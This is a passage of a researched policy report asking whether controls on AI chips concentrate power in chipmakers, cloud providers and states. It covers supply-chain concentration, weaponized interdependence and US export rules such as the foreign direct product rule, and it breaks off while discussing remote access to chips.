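# Whether compute chokepoints shift power to chipmakers, cloud providers and the states that control them

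## Why compute controls were proposed as an alternative to watching individuals

Compute controls are rules about who may make, buy, rent or use large quantities of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. "Compute" means computing capacity, which for AI sits mostly in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of such chips. Existing controls, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, include the US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, and the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Some researchers want to go much further, chiefly so that nobody can build dangerous AI unnoticed. Supporters say a government could enforce such rules at a few factories and data centres without watching private individuals. Critics ask who would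 end up in charge of those factories and data centres.

### The argument for watching everyone

These proposals respond to the fear that technology might one day let a handful of people do as much damage as a war. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explored this fear in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball rather than a black one because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

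Bostrom then imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on research fails because someone eventually leaks or rediscovers the method. Confiscating the materials also fails because glass is everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people start destroying cities, and the survivors live with paid informers, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring.

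Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

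Bostrom's conclusion about surveillance depends on those few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or some eight thousand people worldwide. Punishment does not deter them, and changing their minds helps little unless it reaches nearly all of them. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how few it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the ingredients are also widely available, the state has to catch each of these people before they act, and because it cannot know in advance who they are, it has to watch everybody. In the "High-tech Panopticon", his vignette of such a system, all citizens wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI software passes anything suspicious to an officer. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring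 the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom did not recommend building a system to watch individuals. He left open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, warned that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and declined to judge whether it would be good overall.

### Controlling chips instead of people

The same paper describes a milder option for some technologies. If a dangerous act needs a scarce ingredient, a state can control access to that ingredient. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Whether this approach would work for AI depends largely on whether dangerous AI needs scarce ingredients, as a real nuclear bomb does, or could be made from common ones, like the paper's imaginary bomb made of glass and a battery.

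In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and 17 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities argue that computing power is easier to control than the other main inputs to the most capable AI, data and algorithms. Once somebody publishes data or an algorithm, copies cost almost nothing, and governments have a poor record of withdrawing published information. The United States, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

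Proponents of compute controls name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip when they wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building that houses it needs permits and a large power supply, and it is visible in satellite images, although the images do not show what the chips are computing. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse a user, in the crudest case by unplugging the chip. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Its supply is also concentrated, with fewer than three companies at several steps of production.

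Concentration differs from the other features on this list because it comes from cost and history and could change, whereas a data centre's power draw comes from physics. Ansari warns that the opportunity to use this concentration may be closing. By the estimates Ansari collects, the on-chip controls that the stricter proposals need would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread, and chip production may not stay this concentrated for much longer than that.

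Sastry and colleagues see three uses for the four properties. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies might report very large training runs, or an international registry might record where each chip goes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds identity checks on buyers and checks on a chip's location after the sale. Allocation means influencing who gets capacity, for example by steering chips towards defensive research or by slowing everyone down. Enforcement means stopping someone, and here they discuss physical limits on how many chips can be linked together, chips that a regulator can disable remotely, and training runs that start only after several parties have approved them cryptographically. Sastry and colleagues do not endorse the whole list, and they disagree among themselves about which of these ideas, if any, would be desirable.

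Compute controls do not require governments to inspect personal computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and that renting enough of them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024. It argues that if inspectors can account for nearly all of these chips and verify that their uses are harmless, governments can be confident, without universal surveillance, that nobody is building dangerous AI in secret.

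The most ambitious version so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control chips to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the controls. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would all register with the government and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them. The post compares this to American rules for makers of Xanax, which hardly affect anyone who does not make the drug. The comparison is slightly awkward because pharmacies also enter each customer in a database. A group trying to avoid the controls by using ordinary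 devices would, by *Plan A*'s estimate, need 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world to train one leading model, which nobody could enlist in secret.

Advocates of chip controls admit that the controls reach the people who make the most capable models but mostly miss those who run or alter existing ones. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model anyone could download, with $200 and a single chip. Some specialised systems never needed much hardware. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The compute needed for any given level of ability also falls every year. Advocates reply that the frontier moves too, so as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best systems at any moment will come from a few large data centres. This is a fair reply to worries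 about the frontier, but it does less to address the threat from Bostrom's eight thousand, who need only a model that is good enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) accepts that the deal stops working once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, and that preventing this altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". On this account, chip controls delay Bostrom's problem, perhaps by a couple of decades.

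### From the lithography machine to the rented chip

Tracing Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, is the easiest way to see which firms such a regime would rely on.

The chip supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* lists several Japanese firms, including Tokyo Electron, that supply other essential equipment. US export controls extend to ASML's machines, as Ansari notes, so the US government also has a say in where they go.

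Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells the chip. It faces some competition in design from its own customers Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres. Nvidia's chip is made in Taiwan by TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

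Each Rubin processor then needs eight stacks of fast memory, which SK hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Server makers build 72 of the processors into a rack, a cabinet that looks like a large refrigerator. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) describes how Taiwan's server makers do this work for Nvidia's platforms and for Google's and Amazon's own chips. One of them, Foxconn, is to supply data centres built in containers, each holding seven racks. By December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 processors, a month.

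The racks go to the big cloud companies and to some newer ones that specialise in AI. The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most AI developers rent time on chips instead of owning them. The provider knows who each customer is, how many chips they are renting and for how long, and can end the rental remotely.

A compute chokepoint is a stage in the compute supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. A gatekeeper is a firm or state that can grant, refuse or set conditions on access at a chokepoint. Gatekeepers differ considerably in what they can control. ASML can stop a factory from ever making leading chips, but it cannot control chips already installed in data centers. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, but only its own customer, who may find another provider.

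### What the objection says

If compute controls work exactly as their designers hope, inspectors visit factories and data centres, and nobody monitors what particular people do with their computers. A licensing office, a chipmaker or a cloud company may still decide which laboratories, businesses and countries can build or use advanced AI. The objection that controls concentrate power is about this ability to withhold the technology, so it can apply even to a regime that avoids surveillance of individuals.

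thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, puts this bluntly. The writer, who says they played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks that whoever ran a strict regime "would necessarily possess great power", because the controls have to be severe and because so much depends on the chips. Uranium is a poor precedent, on this view. A state can guard uranium and leave everyone on the electricity grid alone, whereas an AI chip is itself the general-purpose tool, and to control it is to control what people do with it. (The writer also doubts that strict controls could spare users' privacy, which is a separate dispute.)

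Better drafting may not remove the problem. Compute is easy to govern because access to it can be denied and its supply is concentrated, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same features make it a lever for states and corporations. Sastry and colleagues themselves say that more central authority over compute carries serious risks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review of Plan A, observes that the scenario describes in detail how each government could halt the other's data centres but includes almost nothing on how they would agree what to prohibit, so the stronger bargainer gets its way. One reply in the plan's defence is that a race without any deal would leave AI in even fewer hands.

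"Compute controls concentrate power" can mean three different things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The claim that compute controls shift power can mean that they create new power. A cloud company can already stop a customer's training run remotely, but a developer that owns its chips and data centre doesn't depend on a cloud company. If the chips had a built-in off switch, whoever controlled it could stop that developer too. To support this claim, a critic has to identify something that a gatekeeper can do under the controls that nobody could do before.

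Compute controls can transfer power that already exists. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has to choose whom to supply first. If a licensing office takes over part of that choice, it gains power that Nvidia already had. Whether that is a change for the worse depends on who gains the power. A government may answer to courts and voters, but unlike Nvidia, it also has police and an army.

Compute controls can also shift power by making existing power usable. Sastry and colleagues remark in a footnote that compute providers do not seem to use their position for political ends, "though perhaps they will in the future". A law that obliges providers to identify customers, keep records and turn some customers away gives them the staff, procedures and legal cover to do what they could already do in principle. The sign of this shift would be a provider starting to refuse customers it could always have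 refused.

The effect of repeal also depends on which reading is right. If the controls created the power, repeal would remove it, provided someone also disabled the switches. If they moved the power, repeal would return it to the companies. If they only made it usable, the chokepoints at ASML and TSMC would remain, and officials and compliance departments would still know how to use them.

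## How concentrated each layer is and how concentration becomes power

A company with most of a market can raise its prices, but market share alone isn't enough to cut a foreign country off from a technology or find out what that country is building with it. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), tries to explain what else is needed. Its cases are bank messages and internet traffic, but the theory applies fairly well to chips and helps distinguish market shares that matter politically from those that are merely large.

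### How a hub becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman think economic networks tend to concentrate power, whereas many scholars of globalisation expected trade to spread it, since countries that all depend on one another can all hurt one another. A bank joining a payment network wants the one that other banks already use, so the biggest network grows fastest, and eventually most traffic runs through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs to save money, and governments later realise that the hubs can also give them power over other countries.

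A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it or penalise them for using it, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also learn from whatever passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

A government gains either power only if three conditions hold. Users must have no good way around the hub, which rules out oil because its market has too many sellers for a single point of control. The government must also have physical or legal authority over the hub, and if several countries share that authority, they may have to act together. Finally, it needs institutions that can act, such as an agency with the right staff and a law that lets it give orders to private companies.

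The clearest case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena the copy of the records that SWIFT kept in Virginia, and SWIFT secretly supplied them for years. The records had been just as revealing in 1992, but the power they offered became usable once an agency had a reason and a legal theory for demanding them.

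SWIFT became a chokepoint a decade later. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, prohibited it from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and getting them reconnected became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have done this alone. But in 2018 Washington again threatened sanctions over Iran, and SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections. So states that share a hub may need each other's agreement less than the theory suggests, at least when one of them is the United States.

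On the internet, the US government relied mainly on one of the two powers, surveillance. Under the PRISM programme it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, and it tapped the cables and exchange points on its own soil. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." The government mostly did not order those companies to cut other countries off, because it lacked the legal tools and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

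Watching through the compute supply chain would not require anyone's files. Nvidia's order book shows which companies and countries are about to expand. The factories that make the most advanced chips serve Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as Zeng (2026) of the market research firm IDC notes, so TSMC can see how much capacity each of several competing designers has booked. A cloud company knows when a laboratory suddenly wants many more chips. American and Chinese law already oblige those countries' companies to give their governments data on request, wherever in the world they store it. A government could put together a good picture of its rivals' AI programmes this way without reading a word that any individual typed. (It might not stop there. The Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace particular people.)

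Farrell and Newman write mainly about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as a condition in which an "actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition can include companies, which suits compute because Nvidia or Google could refuse a customer without a government asking them to. It also makes clear that whoever controls the hub can benefit without cutting anyone off, because the other side knows that it could.

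A state that uses its control of a hub as leverage weakens that leverage over time, because other states look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by working on wireless. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

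### The suppliers

Lithography meets the first condition, the lack of a substitute, about as fully as it can be met. ASML still has a monopoly on EUV machines, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, put its share of the whole lithography market, including older types of machine, at about 94 per cent in 2024. But ASML makes only around 15 per cent of the parts in an EUV machine and buys the rest from more than 5,000 suppliers. If one of them makes a part that nobody else can, that firm (or its government) also has a chokepoint, which lithography market shares would not show.

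TSMC's share of chip manufacturing depends on what one counts. For the most advanced AI chips it is around 90 per cent, on the UN estimate given earlier. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5 per cent of total foundry revenue, Samsung at 5.9 and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4. IDC also counts companies that manufacture their own designs, and on that wider measure Zeng expects TSMC to reach 44 per cent this year. The 90 per cent figure is the relevant one for controls on AI.

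Even TSMC's lead is not quite secure. Intel and Samsung both had chips from the newest manufacturing generation, 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were for laptops and phones, though, and making a good phone chip does not guarantee a foundry orders from Nvidia. Taiwan's exposure to China is a separate problem for anyone relying on TSMC.

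Gizmodo reports the usual figure for chip design, that Nvidia's competitors hold only 10 per cent of the market for AI GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. That figure leaves out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, which make up nearly 4 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in operations per second.) So Nvidia designed at most about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Its hold is strongest over buyers who can't design their own chips, which is nearly all of them.

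Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and the American firm Micron at 18. A year earlier their shares were 64, 15 and 21 per cent. Samsung may since have moved ahead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports the investment bank Bernstein's estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of this memory in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) gives the same three firms 87 per cent of revenue from ordinary memory chips in the third quarter, but in that market the Chinese company CXMT raised its share from 4 to 10 per cent in a year.

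### Owners and tenants

Further down the chain, the firms are bigger but there are more of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any of the largest American owners, and their share had been falling.

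These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and observed data centres. They leave out chips smuggled into China, which may number 100,000 or more a year, though that would not close a gap of millions. They also credit a cloud company with chips that outside investors partly own. Their age is a more serious limitation, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it has grown at a similar rate since, most of the chips running in December 2026 were installed after the count.

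Since most AI developers rent, ownership is only half the picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
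| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI was probably the largest user on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, SpaceXAI mostly used its own chips, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta mainly used compute their parent companies owned.

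A tenant is easier to cut off than an owner, but how much easier depends on who is doing the cutting. Both laboratories have spread their contracts around. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and this year took over an entire data centre that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had built for itself. So no single landlord could shut either of them down, though losing one would hurt, particularly in a year when the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May. The landlords need their tenants as well. OpenAI alone planned to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026. None of this diversification helps against an order from the US government, which could bind every supplier on both lists. (Some of these landlords also compete with their tenants in AI, which causes trouble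 of its own.)

The wide intervals in the table also illustrate the panopticon effect. Epoch AI has to rely on limited public information, and its upper figure for Google DeepMind is two and a half times its lower one, while Google knows the actual number. Each of OpenAI's cloud providers knows part of OpenAI's total, and a government that could question all of them would know the full amount.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, running freely downloadable models, and doing biology research. A gatekeeper with authority over all large chip purchases would have power over all of these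 uses, including many that nobody considers dangerous.

Compute may quickly become more concentrated among AI developers. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. A few companies that own compute and a few that rent it would then account for most of the world's AI compute, and controls on "large users" would apply to two or three companies.

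### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced AI chips alone contributes 8,100.

Ownership of AI chips looks far less concentrated on this measure. If the five hyperscalers split their 71 per cent evenly, each would have 14.2 per cent and their squared shares would add up to about 1,010, roughly the same as for a market of ten equal competitors. The true figure is somewhat higher, because equal shares give the lowest possible total and Google is well ahead. With Google at 25 per cent, Meta at 10 and the other three at 12 each, the total would be about 1,160.

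But all five are American companies, and the US government can give orders to each of them. Counted as one owner, they have a concentration score of 71², or about 5,040.

Which number to use depends on who is refusing whom. A start-up that Microsoft turns away can try Oracle, so 1,010 is about right for it, but a company that the US government has forbidden all five to serve faces one seller. The table applies both methods to each layer, counting only the firms named.

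| Layer | Shares | Index by firm | Index by home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Making the most advanced AI chips | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Designing AI GPUs | Nvidia about 90% | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory, mid-2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3,910 | 7,210 |
| Owning AI chips, end of 2025 | five US hyperscalers 71% | about 1,010 | 5,040 |

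Memory is the most instructive layer because its concentration fell by firm but rose by country. In the year to mid-2026, the index by firm fell from about 4,760 to 3,910 because Samsung took business from SK hynix. Both firms are South Korean, and the country's share rose from 79 to 83 per cent, so the index by country rose from about 6,680 to 7,210. Buyers got more competition, while the South Korean government's position became slightly stronger.

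Counting by country has its own flaws. It counts the Netherlands as having full control of EUV lithography, though American export controls already apply to ASML's machines. It also treats the United States as a single owner, when the government may lack the legal authority or the will to act as one, as it lacked them with the internet.

Neither column shows how long it takes to replace a supplier or how scarce supply is. A customer can replace a cloud company in weeks or months if capacity is available, whereas ASML's rivals have had decades to copy EUV and have not managed it. Micron's 18 per cent adds only 324 points to the memory index, but if SK hynix and Samsung have sold everything they can make, Micron decides whether the next customer gets any memory at all. Such a shortage is plausible, since TrendForce describes TSMC's most advanced production lines as fully booked, and the OECD,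 a group of mostly rich countries, lists demand in excess of supply among the general features of the compute industry.

The OECD also lists increasing integration between layers and a growing number of cross-shareholdings and partnerships. Google shows why this integration matters. It takes up only a fifth of one row in the table, but it designs AI chips, owns more AI compute than any other company, rents some of it to Anthropic and OpenAI, and runs a laboratory that competes with both. Adding up separate indices for each layer would miss the leverage that comes from being in several layers at once. A rival could perhaps accept Google as a supplier or as a competitor, but has more to worry about when Google is both.

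### Where the chips stand

A government can act on companies headquartered in its country or on data centers located there, and the two give it different powers. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is the first attempt to map the data centers, using a census of where the biggest cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. It sorts countries into "Compute North", which host chips suitable for training AI models, "Compute South", which host chips better suited to running existing models, and "Compute Desert", which host no public cloud AI chips. A state with training chips on its soil can set conditions on how companies develop a model, while a state with only chips for running models has to wait until the finished model arrives.

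Nobody seems to have an up-to-date map of where all the chips are. Epoch AI tracks who owns them but not their location, and notes that American companies often build abroad. The more recent figures are indirect. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) found that 60 per cent of installed servers were in Europe and North America, which have 17 per cent of the world's people, but it counted servers of all kinds. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that high-income countries bought 84 per cent of United States cloud computing exports in 2023 and upper-middle-income countries 14 per cent, while the share of low-income countries rounded to zero. These figures suggest that the immediate problem for the poorest countries is lack of access rather than the risk of losing it. A licensing regime might still matter to them later if it froze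 the present distribution.

Hosting data centres does not bring much independence either. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from Oxford and Aalto universities that builds on the earlier census, distinguishes how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. A state whose only large data centre belongs to Microsoft and runs on Nvidia chips has compute on its territory, but depends on US companies for both the data centre and the chips. Its officials can inspect the building or cut off the electricity, but the US government could order Microsoft to stop serving local customers or stop Nvidia from sending replacement chips.

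The United States scores well on all three measures. China also has its own data centres, owners and chips, though far fewer. The scheme leaves out chip manufacturing. Including it would sharply lower the American score, because American chip designers rely on Taiwan's TSMC.

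## How US export rules reach chips made and used in other countries

In September 2020 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which had been its second-largest customer. It did so to comply with a US regulation, the foreign direct product rule, although no Taiwanese law required it to stop. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and could send them to China without passing through the United States, but the rule brings goods made abroad under US export law when their makers used US technology or equipment. This gives the US government a say in parts of the supply chain where American companies have a small share or none. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, has widened the rule several times since. In November 2026 BIS also began to control who may rent AI chips in data centres abroad.

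### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

Export law ordinarily applies to goods that leave a country, but the US foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods that were never in the United States. BIS wrote the current version for AI chips in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), most of which it has since withdrawn. The foreign direct product provision survived, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

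The first test is how the chip was made. A chip qualifies if it is the "direct product", meaning the immediate output, of technology or software in any of 27 categories on the US control list, which cover electronics, computing and telecommunications. It also qualifies if the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, so a single machine can be enough. The machine can be foreign-made if its maker used the listed American technology to build it. This second condition covers almost all chipmakers, because leading foundries all use tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

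The rules also depend on what the chip can do, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. This puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. For example, 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 8,000. The control list includes data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with a lot of computing power for their area.

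The rule also requires the seller to have "knowledge" of the chip's destination, which can be anywhere in the world. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a company's efforts not to find out. This condition hardly matters any more for the basic rule, since every seller knows that a chip is going somewhere in the world, but it matters a good deal for the stricter controls on particular buyers and uses.

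Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000 and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. US export law covers the chip because the foundry uses American etching machines and the chip is fast enough to be on the control list, even though the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all foreign. This does not in itself ban the sale, but it allows BIS to require a licence, which it does for delivery to China.

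If the company asked the foundry to deliver to its subsidiary in Malaysia instead, the foundry would still need a licence, because since November 2023 BIS has required one for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyers are. The company might also slow the chip down until its TPP is below 4,800, but since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry has had to presume that an advanced chip belongs on the control list unless it can show otherwise. Sending only the design files would not help either, because the rule separately covers technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for producing a chip.

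The same rule covers most of Nvidia's foreign sales. A chip that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan can go to Brazil without entering the United States. If the rule didn't exist, BIS would have a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over that chip.

### From one company to the whole world

The United States first adopted a foreign direct product rule in 1959, and for most of the next sixty years it covered a fairly narrow set of sensitive technologies. BIS then broadened it to restrict Huawei's supply of chips. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving goods covered by US export law without a licence. Most TSMC chips were not covered, so TSMC kept making them for Huawei. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foundry had made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips until BIS restricted those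 too in August. Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2021, though part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone business.

In October 2022 BIS applied the idea to a whole country instead of a company, covering AI chips for any buyer in China. The test combined a chip's computing speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added one based on computing power per unit of area. It also required licences for shipments to Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad and to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. BIS presented the package as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

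Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts that BIS issued further foreign direct product rules in December 2024, mainly covering chipmaking equipment. The rules exempted equipment from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted controls on much of this equipment, and their companies, Tokyo Electron and ASML, would have been the hardest to replace. Exempt states handle licensing themselves but are expected to do so for much the same purpose. The exemptions therefore divide control over exports among a few governments but do little for buyers, because the Dutch government now blocks sales that the US government might otherwise have blocked.

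The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, went furthest. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, but companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could buy them nearly freely after signing a certificate. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, could expect refusals, and most other countries got quotas. Even allied buyers had to promise not to rent their chips to companies from outside the allied group for training the largest closed models, unless BIS agreed.

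The Diffusion Rule also applied the foreign direct product idea to AI models, on the theory that control of a chip carries over to what people make with it. If a company abroad trained a sufficiently advanced closed model on American-controlled chips, the model's weights (the numbers that contain what it has learned) would come under US export law. A version that someone else later fine-tuned would also be covered.

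Chip companies and several governments protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement about Chinese-headquartered buyers into its own worldwide licence requirement, so exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country that had needed no licence before. BIS did not confirm that they did until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to switch anything off.

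On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed them with American software, or had them made with American equipment, without a licence. US regulations prohibit anyone from selling, financing, servicing or using goods they know were involved in an export violation. A Malaysian company that installed Ascend chips in Malaysia might therefore be breaking American law. BIS first announced that using these chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks, which changed the tone more than the legal theory.

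BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, but it kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster note. Advanced AI chips in Germany or India therefore remain under US jurisdiction, even though BIS does not currently require a licence to ship them there in ordinary cases. Washington could extend the licence requirement to another country without claiming new legal authority. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US already has the legal authority that a government needs over a hub, and that authority reaches almost every country, though BIS uses it only in some.

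### Renting instead of importing

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. A company in Singapore or Malaysia would buy the chips, install them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and sell computing time to customers in China. The chips stayed in Malaysia, while the customers sent queries and received results over the network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export regulations.

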